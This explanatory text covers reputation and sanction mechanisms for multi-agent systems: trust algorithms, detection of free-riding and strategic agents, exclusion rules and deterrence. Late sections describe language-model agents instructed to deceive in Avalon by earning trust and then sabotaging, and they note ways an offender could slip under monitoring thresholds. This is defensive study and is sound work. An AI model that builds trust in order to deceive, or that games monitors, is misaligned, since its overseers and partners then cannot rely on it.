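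So far, every rater's opinion has counted equally, but an agent that relies on reports from others will want to give more weight to raters with good judgement. Jøsang and Ismail scale down ratings from raters with weak reputations. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own table of scores and discounts second-hand reports, accepting them only if they come from witnesses it trusts or pass a test of how far they deviate.

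But a rater's reputation also depends on ratings, and so on the reputations of the peers who gave them. Kamvar and colleagues' EigenTrust algorithm resolves this circularity for a whole network at once. Its basic assumption is that peers who provide authentic files are also likely to give honest ratings.

Each peer *i* first subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones to get a balance, s_ij. It then sets negative balances to zero and divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

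c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) ÷ Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Without this division, a peer could increase its influence just by reporting enormous numbers. To learn about a peer *k* it has never met, *i* asks the peers it knows and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it:

t_ik = Σ_j c_ij × c_jk

It can then ask their acquaintances, and so on. In a well-connected network, all peers eventually arrive at the same list of scores, whatever their starting point. The list is stable because one more round of asking leaves it unchanged:

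t_k = Σ_j c_jk × t_j

A peer's score is the sum of the trust others place in it, weighted by their own scores. The list of all peers' scores is called the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values, which explains the algorithm's name. A peer's score is also the share of time that someone wandering through the network would spend there if they always moved from a peer to one that it trusts.

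For example, A places all its trust in B. B splits its trust equally between A and C, and C places all of its trust in A. The stable scores must satisfy

A = ½B + C, B = A, C = ½B

and must add up to 1. The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The peers can find it by repetition, starting from equal scores:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
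| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If a free-rider D joins and nobody rates it well, its score drops to 0 after one round, and its ratings of others then carry no weight. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds for 1,000 peers.

#### Pre-trusted peers

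The simple version can fail if the network isn't well connected. Two peers that trust only each other would keep whatever share of the total they started with, even if no one else trusted them. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few peers known to be reliable, such as the network's founders, and reserve a fraction *a* of all trust for them in every round:

t_k = (1 − a) × Σ_j c_jk × t_j + a × p_k

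Here p_k is the peer's share of this reserved trust, which is zero for ordinary peers. If C is the only pre-trusted peer in the example and *a* is 0.1, the scores become 0.39 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.26 for C. The isolated pair's share would now shrink by a tenth each round towards zero. Peers that trust nobody, or have downloaded nothing, also pass their trust to the pre-trusted peers. The scheme therefore depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well, and Kamvar and colleagues leave open how to do so in general.

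The simulations included 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and malicious peers that always sent fake files and made up as much as 70 per cent of the total. When the malicious peers acted individually, about 10 per cent of downloads were fake. Many of these came from good peers, which were set to send a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

#### What the scores leave out

Setting negative balances to zero loses information. Suppose a peer has had ten good downloads from J, thirty fake ones from K and no dealings with L. Its trust values are 1 for J, 0 for K and 0 for L, so a known offender gets the same value as a newcomer. Kamvar and colleagues direct 10 per cent of requests to peers with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance, so known offenders get some of those requests too. A peer can privately remember what K did to it, but it can't warn others through the global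 scores.

If trust values could be negative, a bad rating from a distrusted peer would count as a good one, because multiplying the negative rating by the peer's negative trust value gives a positive number.

Scoring a peer by its good dealings minus its bad ones also hides how often it cheats. A provider with 60 good files and 50 fakes has a balance of 10, the same as one with 10 good files and no fakes. The beta formula gives the first about 0.54 and the second about 0.92. Buchegger and Le Boudec, who worked on networks of mobile devices, argue for recording both good and bad conduct because they are interested in misbehaviour as a share of everything a device does.

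Finally, a single score combines very different kinds of work. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent with expertise in both medicine and data science, which one number can't represent. A single score can be worse than none, because an agent can earn trust in one field and abuse it in another. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) reports a simulation in which disguised attackers succeeded 38 per cent of the time when agents used one EigenTrust score for all topics, but 22 per cent when they picked partners at random. Separate scores for each topic did no better than random choice. A version that linked the topic scores, updated the pre-trusted peers and added penalties cut the rate to 3 per cent, though it is more complicated to build and govern.

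### Where to keep the ratings

A central store is the simplest way to keep ratings. Jøsang and Ismail assume one, and Cairn keeps all its ratings in a central log that allows additions but no changes. Cairn's operators can rerun the log to reproduce any score or try a new formula on old ratings. However, everyone has to trust whoever runs the store.

EigenTrust has no central store of scores, and it can't let peers report their own because a malicious peer would lie. Instead, it assigns each peer several "score managers" from among the other peers. A hash function chooses them by turning a peer's identifier into a practically unpredictable position in the network. Peers can't choose their own positions, so none can arrange to manage its own score. Anyone who wants a peer's score asks all of that peer's managers and accepts the majority answer. A manager that leaves the network hands its records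 to a neighbour.

Edenhofer and colleagues do without managers by having each agent carry the ratings it receives. They took the idea from ants, which recognise nestmates by a scent that an ant can't remove or hide. A submitter that receives a sound result writes a short message containing the worker's identity, a trust value and the time, signs it with a private key and sends it to the worker. When another agent considers dealing with that worker, it asks for the messages from a period of its choice, checks the signatures and computes the reputation itself. The worker can't forge or alter a rating, and the time stamp stops it from passing off copies of one message as several ratings.

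A worker, unlike an ant, can delete the ratings it carries. It has no reason to keep bad ones, so the scheme can circulate only good ratings. Agents may still privately store bad ratings of partners they have dealt with, but a stranger cannot tell how many of a worker's dealings went wrong. An egoist that completes 100 units and falsifies 20 of them can present 80 good ratings, more than an honest worker that has completed 50 units.

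Edenhofer and colleagues compared their scheme of carried ratings with reputation managers in the simulated grid. One experiment started with 80 adaptive agents and 20 egoists, and gradually replaced adaptive agents with ones that worked properly but gave false ratings. The speedup of the honest agents stayed fairly stable with carried ratings and fell steadily with managers. Another experiment replaced adaptive agents with egoists that also lied in their ratings. Carried ratings gave better results than managers once these lying egoists made up about 11 per cent of the population. With managers, honest agents would have been better off working alone when more than a quarter of the agents were dishonest. When nearly everyone was honest, managers gave better results because they could pass on bad ratings as well as good ones.

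The crossover point probably overstates the advantage of the carried ratings. Edenhofer and colleagues assumed the worst case for managers, in which dishonest managers and dishonest raters cooperate to reverse every rating and do the greatest possible harm. They acknowledge that without this cooperation, a dishonest manager would sometimes reverse a false rating and accidentally make it true. The comparison also removes the managers and drops all bad ratings at the same time, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from carrying signed messages and how much a system with managers could get by ignoring bad ratings.

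In the model of Lygizou and Kalles, the rated agent keeps a record of its own failures. A provider stores a value between 0 and 1 for each customer, raises it after good feedback and lowers it after bad, and uses the value to decide whether it is competent to accept the next task. It can take this record with it when it moves to another network. Agents keep the bad entries because the model assumes that they are honest and willing; a free-rider or malicious agent could ignore those entries.

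## Telling free-riders and malicious agents from honest ones

A low reputation shows that an agent's partners were dissatisfied, but the agent may be lazy, hostile, broken or just busy. To find out which, other agents have to look at what it got bad ratings for, and when. Each type of offender leaves a typical pattern in the record, but some honest agents show the same patterns.

| Type | Sign in the record | Honest agents that can look the same |
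|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | Refuses most requests, and receives far more work than it does | One with a full queue; one that nobody asks |
| Egoist | Its results fail checks | One with a faulty machine |
| Strategic | Long good runs, then a run of refusals or false results | One that is overloaded or breaks down for a while |

### Free-riders and egoists

The balance of work helps to separate free-riders from honest workers with full queues:

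work ratio = units others computed for the agent ÷ units the agent computed for others

Suppose two agents have each refused 6 of 20 requests, and others have computed 38 units for each of them. The first has computed 40 units for others and the second only 2, so their ratios of work received to work done are 0.95 and 19. The first agent's queue was probably full of other agents' work, which is a good reason to refuse more.

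The ratio can also be misleading. An honest agent with a slow machine may do little for others because it gets few requests, even though it has never refused anyone. An agent with both many refusals and a high ratio is much more likely to be a free-rider than one with only a high ratio. Each partner sees only its own dealings with an agent, so members have to pool their records to calculate the ratio.

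An egoist accepts work, so its refusals and work ratio look normal, and a submitter can detect it only by checking its results. The egoists in the grid simulations described earlier falsified one result in five. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false result from such an agent, a submitter needs 11 work units if it checks every result, and about 114 if it checks one in ten.

A single failed check is weak evidence of dishonesty. An honest machine that gets 1 per cent of its results wrong has a 39 per cent chance of failing at least one of 50 checks. If the community acts only after three failures in 50, the chance that it acts against this machine is 1.4 per cent, and the rule still catches 99.9 per cent of these egoists.

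Counting an agent's failures cannot reveal its intent, since an honest agent with a defect that spoils one result in five looks exactly like an egoist. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanism for vehicles and roadside units that share sensor data. The mechanism isolates faulty and malicious agents in the same way, because a car that relies on a wrong report may crash whatever the reason for the error.

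Checking results takes computing time, so Kantert concentrated checks on workers with poor reputations. In one experiment, 100 workers rendered film frames, and 20 of them always returned wrong results, no two of which matched. An existing volunteer system completed 26.7 frames per second by sending each frame to two random workers and trying again if their results differed. Kantert's system requested more copies from workers with worse reputations and grouped distrusted workers with trusted ones who could outvote them. It completed 56.8 frames per second, and both systems accepted only correct frames. However, Kantert's system saves time by leaving trusted workers mostly unchecked, so an agent could earn trust in order to cheat later.

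### What a threshold costs

Suppose a community excludes any agent that refuses 5 or more of 20 requests. An honest agent refuses 10 per cent of requests because its queue is full. If each refusal is independent of the others, the chance that it refuses exactly *k* of the 20 is

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* requests out of 20. Adding this up for every *k* from 5 to 20 gives 4.3 per cent, the probability of a false exclusion.

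That risk applies to every batch of 20. If the community repeats the test on each new batch, it has a 36 per cent chance of excluding this agent within 200 requests. The real chance is somewhat higher, because a full queue stays full for a while, so refusals come in runs and a bad batch is more likely.

Overload has a much larger effect. If it raises the refusal rate among honest agents to 30 per cent, the same rule excludes an honest agent 76 per cent of the time. In a community of 90 honest agents and 10 free-riders that refuse everything, the rule would normally exclude the 10 free-riders and about 4 honest agents in the first batch. Under overload it would exclude the free-riders and about 69 honest agents, so nearly nine in ten of the excluded agents would be honest.

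One possible remedy is to wait for more evidence before excluding an agent. The table below gives the probability of exclusion under four rules for an honest agent under normal load, an honest agent under overload, and an agent that avoids work by refusing half of all requests.

| Exclude after | Honest, refuses 10% | Honest, refuses 30% | Unwilling, refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals in 20 | 4.3% | 76% | 99% |
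| 25 refusals in 100 | 0.001% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10 refusals in 20 | under 0.001% | 4.8% | 59% |
| 40 refusals in 100 | under 0.001% | 2.1% | 98% |

If agents are judged on 100 requests instead of 20, and the threshold for exclusion stays at a quarter refused, false exclusions almost disappear in normal times but become more likely under overload. This is because more observations give a more precise estimate of an agent's refusal rate, and under overload an honest agent's true rate is above a quarter. Protecting honest agents under overload therefore requires a higher threshold. Raising it to half of 20 requests protects them but fails to exclude 41 per cent of unwilling agents. Combining the longer record with a higher threshold works well, but it lets a free-rider exploit the others for five times as many requests before anyone acts.

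To adjust the threshold for load, the community has to know the load. It could compare each agent's refusal rate with the others' rates in the same period, so that an agent stands out only if it refuses much more often than they do. This works while most agents are honest. If there were many free-riders, they would raise the average refusal rate and become harder to detect.

#### Appeals

In Kantert's grid, a worker accused of refusing work without good reason can also defend itself by telling a third party which submitters it is working for. The third party can then check with those submitters. A free-rider would have nobody to name, so this check should catch one acting alone, though colluding agents could vouch for one another.

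Müller and colleagues built a fuller procedure that uses a central broker as a neutral judge. When a vehicle receives conflicting reports, it notifies the broker, which temporarily suspends every agent involved and examines the evidence. The broker groups the reports that agree and takes the largest group as its reference, so several less trusted agents can overrule a highly trusted one that suddenly starts sending wrong reports. To break ties, it may use hidden observers, which are trusted agents that watch without sending data. Agents whose reports prove correct gain extra trust.

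The suspension briefly and wrongly excludes every honest agent involved. That seems reasonable where a wrong report could cause a crash, but less so in a grid where the worst outcome is a lost work unit. The procedure also depends on the broker being honest, which Müller and colleagues assume because a mobile network operator would run the broker.

#### Three strikes

Edenhofer, Stifter and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Surveillance Strategies to Identify Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated an explicit community with a threshold for expulsion. In most runs, the manager watched 10 or 30 per cent of the members at a time and expelled any member it saw commit a third offence, but every offence lapsed after a set time. Of the 100 agents, 70 accepted every request and 30 were sloppy, accepting between 50 and 90 per cent depending on the run.

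When offences lapsed after 250 time steps, the manager expelled almost nobody, because the first offence had lapsed before it detected the third. Expulsions increased as offences stayed on record longer, levelling off at about 5,000 steps. When the manager could watch only a few members, it generally did better by choosing those with low reputations or many accusations than by picking at random. Reputation was the better guide when there were several communities, because an expelled agent kept its reputation but not its accusations when it moved to another one.

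Edenhofer and colleagues count more expulsions as better performance. This makes sense in their simulation, where only sloppy agents ever refused requests, but for the same reason their results can't show how often the rule would expel honest agents. A sloppy agent that accepts 90 per cent of requests refuses as often as the busy honest agent in the example above. If the manager saw and remembered every refusal, it would expel that honest agent after 30 requests on average.

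### Strategic agents and the consistency measure

A strategic agent has a good record when it starts to cheat, so a rule based on totals catches it late or not at all. Zhang, Wei and Yu (2009), in *On the Modeling of Honest Players in Reputation Systems*, describe two versions of this strategy. In a hibernating attack, the agent builds its reputation until its chosen victims trust it, then cheats them one after another. In a periodic attack, it cheats until its score falls to a certain level, behaves well until the score recovers, then cheats again.

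Kantert tested a defence against the periodic version in the simulated grid. The experiment, first reported in *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop* (Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2015), used 100 honest agents and 50 strategic ones. Each condition had 100 runs of 300,000 time steps, or ticks. In the third condition, a new rule from tick 100,000 let workers refuse any submitter whose behaviour was too inconsistent, without getting a bad rating for it.

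| Condition | Speedup of honest agents | Speedup of strategic agents |
|---|---|---|
| No strategic agents | 11.74 | none present |
| 50 strategic agents | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| 50 strategic agents, rule from tick 100,000 | 6.75 | 2.49 |

Strategic agents cut the honest agents' speedup by more than half, and got almost the same speedup themselves while doing much less work. The rule raised the honest agents' speedup from 5.29 to 6.75. Their speedup had a standard deviation of about 1.25 between runs in both conditions with attackers, but over 100 runs a rise of this size is far too large to be chance.

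The averages in the last row include the 100,000 ticks before the rule began. If speedup in that period was the same as in the unprotected runs, honest agents must have averaged about 7.5 afterwards, roughly a third of the way back to 11.74. The strategic agents ended every run with a speedup below 1, so they no longer had a reason to stay.

An elected monitor had to detect the strategic agents and issue the rule. It detected them in every run with attackers, at tick 24,920 on average (standard deviation 15,301). The rule came later, at a fixed time, to make the runs comparable. To detect the agents, the monitor drew a graph of who trusted whom, grouped agents in similar positions, and classified the groups by how well connected and how widely trusted they were. It did not use the consistency measure. In this experiment the classifier could recognise only one kind of offender, groups of strategic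 agents, so its perfect record is not evidence that it could tell them from free-riders, egoists or honest agents that were performing badly for a while.

#### What the formula measures

The consistency measure was meant to pick up what reputation misses. Let τ be an agent's reputation, calculated as the weighted score. Let *g* be the share of the ratings' total size, ignoring signs, that comes from good ratings, and *b* the share from bad ones. Kantert's formula then amounts to

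consistency = 1 − g × (1 − τ)² − b × (1 + τ)²

The published version has a plus sign before the last term, but there it multiplies the sum of the bad ratings, which is negative.

The shares add up to 1 and their difference is the reputation, so g = (1 + τ) ÷ 2 and b = (1 − τ) ÷ 2. Putting these in gives

g × (1 − τ)² + b × (1 + τ)² = ½ × (1 + τ)(1 − τ) × [(1 − τ) + (1 + τ)] = 1 − τ²

and therefore

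consistency = τ²

Consistency is the square of reputation. Kantert describes the measure as based on the standard deviation, which would require taking the square root of the subtracted part. Consistency would then be 1 − √(1 − τ²), which still depends only on reputation. Anyone who knows an agent's reputation can calculate its consistency, so the measure adds no information.

The rule required a consistency above 0.8. For an agent with a positive reputation, this means a reputation above about 0.89, or 0.98 with the square root. Consistency averaged 0.06 for strategic agents and 0.9999 for honest ones. The strategic agents' average corresponds to a reputation of roughly 0.25, or 0.34 with the square root. A reputation threshold anywhere between the two groups would have separated them equally well, so the experiment supports a stricter reputation threshold.

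Such a bar can exclude honest agents, an effect the experiment didn't measure. If all ratings are equal in size, a reputation of 0.89 allows an agent about one bad rating in 19, and 0.98 allows one in 100. The busy honest agent that refuses 10 per cent of requests has a reputation of 0.8, which is below both thresholds. A consistency of 0.9999 implies that the simulated honest agents got practically no bad ratings, so the experiment didn't test the rule on honest agents with mixed records.

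A strategic agent that knew about the bar could also stay just above it by cheating in only about 5 per cent of its dealings, or 1 per cent under the stricter reading. The bar would then limit the damage without removing the agent.

### Using the order of ratings

To add information that the totals lack, a measure has to use the order of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe two traders who each have 90 good transactions out of 100. One trader's ten bad transactions are spread over the whole history, while the other's are the last ten. Both have a reputation of 0.8 and, by Kantert's formula, the same consistency, yet the second trader looks far more suspicious.

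Their test assumes that an honest agent's failures come from outside causes, such as a slow post office, and strike at random at a steady rate. It works as follows:

1. Divide the agent's history into consecutive windows of equal length, and count the good transactions in each.
2. Estimate the agent's overall rate of good transactions from the full history.
3. Compare the spread of the counts with the spread that pure chance would produce at that rate.
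4. If they differ by more than chance would produce in 95 per cent of honest histories, treat the agent as suspicious. Otherwise, calculate its reputation in the usual way.

With windows of ten transactions, the first trader has about nine good ones in most windows. The second has nine perfect windows and one with no good transactions. If each transaction independently had a 90 per cent chance of being good, a given window would have no good transactions once in ten billion times.

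An agent can pass the test only if its cheating looks like random bad luck at a steady rate. Its reputation then predicts its behaviour fairly well, so others can decide whether to deal with an agent that fails them that often. The test doesn't stop all cheating, but its main benefit seems to be that it pushes strategic agents towards behaviour that an ordinary reputation score can predict.

A few new offences hardly change a long history, but if the test uses only recent transactions, an agent can wait until its old offences drop out. Zhang and colleagues therefore test the full history, then shorter and shorter recent stretches, and treat the agent as suspicious if it fails any of these tests. Each test flags about one honest agent in 20, so the whole series must flag more of them. No version can prevent the first bad transaction after a perfect record, or catch an agent that cheats once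 and leaves for good.

The assumption of a steady rate is weak in a computing grid, because an overloaded honest worker also refuses several requests in a row. A test based on the order of outcomes would mistake that worker for a strategic agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting the model to the workload or the time of day, but this requires the same knowledge of load as adjusting the threshold does.

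Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, build order into the score itself. If R is the agent's average rating in the current period and H a weighted average over earlier periods, then

score = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

The weight γ is small when conduct has improved and large when it has got worse. For example, if α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ is 0.1 for improvements and 1 for declines, an agent that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 scores 0.08 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.3. Without the last term, it would still score 0.8. An agent that improves from 0.4 to 0.9 scores only 0.55. A strategic agent therefore loses its standing quickly and has to behave well for a long time to recover it. Srivatsa and colleagues rely on averaging within each period to absorb honest mistakes. That should be enough for a few errors, but an honest agent that is overloaded for a whole period would take the full penalty.

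Counting an agent's good deals can also mislead, because it ignores their size. *Attacks and Defences*, a textbook chapter on trust systems, describes an attacker that earns an excellent reputation through many small transactions, then steals the money in a huge one and disappears. After 99 honest deals worth 1 each and a fraud worth 100, 99 per cent of the attacker's deals are good, but they make up only about half of the total value. Weighting ratings by value would reveal this only after the fraud. A community could instead limit each agent to deals not much larger than those it has already completed honestly, so that an attacker would have to complete larger deals honestly before each larger theft.

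Similar ideas are now used for agents built on language models. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a tool from industrial quality control that tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The paper's simulations indicate that the range has to adapt as the agents' behaviour develops. An adaptive range should cause fewer false alarms when conditions change for everyone, but an offender might be able to shift it by gradually behaving worse.

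### Deception among language-model agents

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied deceivers that chose their own moves, unlike the simulated strategic agents, which followed a fixed programme. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, played 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. Leaders propose teams for missions, everyone votes on each team, and an evil player on a team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions out of five. Even then, the evil side can win by guessing which player is Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil but has to hide it.

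After each game, the program revealed all the roles and every agent wrote notes on the others, which it could read in later games. In a series of 50 games among the same five agents, these notes turned into reputations. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after he played a good role and never after he played an evil one. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve.

The agents already knew who had been evil when they wrote the notes, so these figures show how they explained each other's conduct in hindsight and aren't evidence that they could recognise a deceiver. Ellawela doesn't report how often good players identified the evil ones during a game.

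Reputation did affect whom the agents chose. In games 21 to 50, the two players described favourably most often were on 46 per cent more mission teams than the two described favourably least often, or 38 per cent more excluding the times they picked themselves. But the program drew new roles at random for every game, so a player's earlier roles did not predict its next one. Past games could at most show the others how that player tends to behave in each role. Some agents saw the danger of relying on past games, and in game 35 Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

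The saboteur in the negotiations Sarker and colleagues ran was easier to identify, probably in part because it kept the same goal throughout. Memory helps most against an agent whose aims don't change. A strategic agent falls in between because it changes its behavior while pursuing the same aims.

The evil players also used the strategic agent's method of letting early missions succeed to gain trust and sabotaging later ones. They did so in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning setting, but in none of the 6 games at the low setting in the same experiment. In other five-player games at the low setting, they did so in 27 of 76. The samples are small. Evil players were instructed to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the results reflect skill at deception, not a tendency to deceive unprompted. Still, the results suggest that a few early good deeds are weaker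 evidence of honesty when an agent can plan ahead.

Win rates come closest to measuring how well memory protected the good side. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, all with five to ten players and at the low reasoning setting. The evil side still won 40 of the 60 games with memory, compared with 48 of the 60 without. With so few games, the difference could be chance.

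## Choosing a sanction and carrying out an exclusion

Once a community decides that an agent is probably misbehaving, it has fewer ways to punish the agent than a human society would. Perreau de Pinninck Bas (2010) points out in *Decentralised Enforcement in Multiagent Networks* that programs feel no pain or shame. A fine is also useless against an agent that refuses to pay. But agents join a network because they need one another, so the others can punish an offender by withholding what it needs.

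### The range of sanctions

The ten-unit job from the first section shows how severe different sanctions are. The agent needs 10,000 steps to do the job alone and 1,250 with ten willing workers.

| Sanction | What the others do | Time for the job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse rating | Lower its score, but still accept its work | 1,250 | 8 |
| Lower priority | Make its units wait behind 1,000 steps of other work | 2,250 | 4.4 |
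| Reduced service | Accept only five of its ten units | 5,000 | 2 |
| Temporary refusal | Accept nothing for a set period | 10,000 | 1 during that period |
| Expulsion | Accept nothing from then on | 10,000 | 1 |

The first three sanctions still leave the agent faster than it would be alone, so they work only if it expects to get full service back by behaving better. Expulsion can be milder than it appears in the table, because an agent expelled from an explicit community can still trade with outsiders, and its speedup stays above 1 unless they refuse it too.

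Systems for language-model agents use similar sanctions. *Deliberative Curation* limits how often an offender may contribute, then suspends its privileges. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) adds talking to the suspect, a response with no equivalent in the grid. The system reminds the agent of its role and task over several turns to try to preserve any useful work it can do, or else removes it from the group. In the fishing game of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can penalise excessive catches, move resources between members or remove a member. How readily they sacrificed one another depended on how scarce the fish were, so a power to remove members that is meant for offenders can also be used against those that did nothing wrong.

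### When the threat of exclusion deters

Suppose an agent gains *g* by cheating once. The others catch it with probability *q* and exclude it permanently, after which it loses *b*, the benefit of membership, in every later round. Agents usually care less about later rounds, partly because they may no longer need the community by then. The agent therefore multiplies a loss one round ahead by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1, a loss two rounds ahead by d², and so on. Its expected loss is

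q × (b × d + b × d² + b × d³ + …) = q × b × d ÷ (1 − d)

and cheating does not pay if

q × b × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ g

For example, if g = 10, b = 2 and d = 0.9, an agent certain to be excluded would lose 2 × 9 = 18. If the others catch half of all offences, the expected loss is 9, which is less than the gain, so the agent cheats. If they catch 60 per cent, the expected loss is 10.8 and it behaves. The same condition applies to an agent that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice each time.

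A community can also exclude an offender for a limited number of rounds, *T*. The factor d ÷ (1 − d) then becomes d × (1 − d^T) ÷ (1 − d), which gives the following minimum exclusion lengths in the example.

| Probability of being caught | Shortest exclusion that deters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 rounds |
| 80% | 12 rounds |
| 60% | 25 rounds |
| 50% | None, however long |

Better detection allows much shorter exclusions. Longer exclusions are a poor substitute for better detection, because an agent gives little weight to rounds far in the future.

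False exclusions harm honest agents and also weaken deterrence. Suppose the community catches 60 per cent of offences but also excludes a well-behaved member by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. Membership is worth less because even an honest agent expects to lose it eventually. The expected loss from cheating therefore falls from 10.8 to about 9.7, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

Even a very short exclusion can deter defection if life outside the group is bad enough. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, analyse a group whose members exclude any defector for one round and then readmit it without further penalty. If agents discount the future only a little, this keeps everyone cooperating until the final round. The result depends on an agent losing more from a round outside the group than it saves by not contributing. That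 assumption fits the paper's opening parable, in which a tribe drives idlers into the wilderness, but it fits the desktop grid less well because an excluded agent can still do its own work, only more slowly.

### Agents that can only be contained

An agent that is about to leave loses nothing through exclusion. Its discount factor is effectively zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero even if the others are certain to catch it. This is why everyone defects in the last round of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model. Even a moderate chance of leaving makes a large difference. If the agent in the example has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each round, its discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.81. It would then lose only about 8.5 from certain, permanent exclusion, so it would cheat for a gain of 10.

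A malicious agent that values harm for its own sake may also be impossible to deter, because the harm is part of its gain. With the original discount factor, the worst the community can threaten is a loss of 18, which won't stop an agent that values the damage at 20. A broken machine can't respond to a threat, and some language-model agents can't learn from a penalty because they keep no memory between sessions. *Deliberative Curation* lets agents and their operators look up the rules and any sanctions in force, and treats sanctions partly as a signal to the operator to step in. If the operator doesn't respond, the remaining purpose of a sanction is containment, which means limiting the damage the agent can do.

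Detection also limits the harm done by agents that cannot be deterred. If the community catches each offence with probability *q* and excludes the offender immediately, such an agent commits an average of 1 ÷ *q* offences before it is excluded. That is two offences if *q* is 50 per cent and ten if it is 10 per cent. Limiting how often the agent may act doesn't reduce this number, but it spreads the offences over a longer time, which gives others a chance to respond. The limit helps only if the agent cannot return under a new identity.

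### Graduated sanctions or immediate exclusion

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many long-lasting communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems set the first penalty too low to affect whether breaking the rules was worthwhile. Penalties then rose depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. The deterrence inequality, by contrast, seems to favour a heavy penalty for the first offence. Ostrom (2009), in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, writes that the small first penalties puzzled her, because the economics of crime had taught her that a penalty must outweigh the gain even when the chance of getting caught is low.

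Her explanation is that the first penalty mainly conveys information. Someone may have broken a rule by mistake or because of a difficult situation, and a small penalty shows them that others noticed but still trust them. It also reassures members who cooperate only as long as others do, and who might stop if an offence passed without comment. In the inequality, a token penalty can raise members' estimate of *q* without raising *b*.

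The evidence for graduated sanctions is indirect. Ostrom cites a review of 33 studies that tested her eight design principles, which include graduated sanctions. Twenty-four supported the principles moderately or strongly, and five were negative. These totals combine the verdicts on all the principles, so they don't show how much graduated sanctions contributed. Ostrom's fishers and farmers also tend to stay in one place, among neighbours who know them, whereas an agent in an open system can leave after its first offence.

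For agents, the better argument for graduated sanctions is probably that they reduce wrongful exclusions. The rule that excludes any agent with five refusals in 20 requests wrongly excludes an honest agent in 4.3 per cent of batches. If the first bad batch brings only a warning and a second in a row brings exclusion, an honest agent has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being excluded over two given consecutive batches, assuming that batches are independent. The warning helps much less under the overload described earlier, when an honest agent fails two batches in a row 58 per cent of the time.

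A warning also lets every agent commit one offence almost without penalty, so a community of 100 could see 100 such offences, and more if warnings expire. This may be acceptable when the offence is a refusal that delays a submitter by a few steps, but not when one false report can cause a crash, as it can among the vehicles studied by Müller and colleagues. Their broker suspends agents first.

#### How long an exclusion should last

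Permanently excluding an agent can backfire by discouraging victims from reporting it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies a community whose members learn of an offence only if the victim reports it. Victims can conceal offences but can't invent them. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are the only members, and Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol before she has heard about it. If Bob reports Ann, he and Carol exclude her for good. Each then has only one partner to lose by cheating, so they can trust each other no more than two isolated agents could. If Bob says nothing, Carol still trusts him as much as she would in the full community, so he can gain more by cheating her.

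Bob is therefore honest only if members never trusted one another with more than an isolated pair could. If agents had to report everything, a community of three could sustain twice as much effort in each partnership as isolated pairs could. With permanent exclusion and voluntary reports, this advantage disappears. It partly returns if offenders can come back, because Bob then expects to deal with Ann again and has more to lose by cheating Carol. Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if agents are patient enough or the community is large enough.

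In an experiment with people, Solda and Villeval (2018), in *Exclusion and Reintegration*, found that group members excluded the least cooperative players and punished repeated offences more severely. Longer exclusions made players more cooperative after their return, but only when the group had not chosen the length. Players who returned sooner were less likely to retaliate, and this difference was larger when the group had chosen the length. A community of people might therefore do better to fix the length by rule than to vote on each case. It is unclear whether this applies to programs, because the effect seems to depend on how people interpret one another's intentions.

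### Excluding an agent without a central authority

Exclusion is easy to carry out if one program controls all communication. *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence for groups of language-model agents, cuts every link to and from an agent that its detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags an honest agent, that agent loses all its contacts at once.

In a network that nobody controls, agents have to close these routes one by one. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2006), in *Friends No More*, propose a way to do this in which each agent has direct links to a few neighbours and can reach everyone else only through them. It works as follows:

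1. An agent looking for a partner asks a neighbour for a list of that neighbour's own neighbours.
2. It picks one of them, and either chooses it as a partner or asks it for a further list.
3. The two partners deal with each other. The agents on the path between them are the mediators.
4. If one partner breaks the norm, the victim can tell the mediators, and only them.
5. Agents that enforce the norm then refuse to deal with the violator and give it no more lists.

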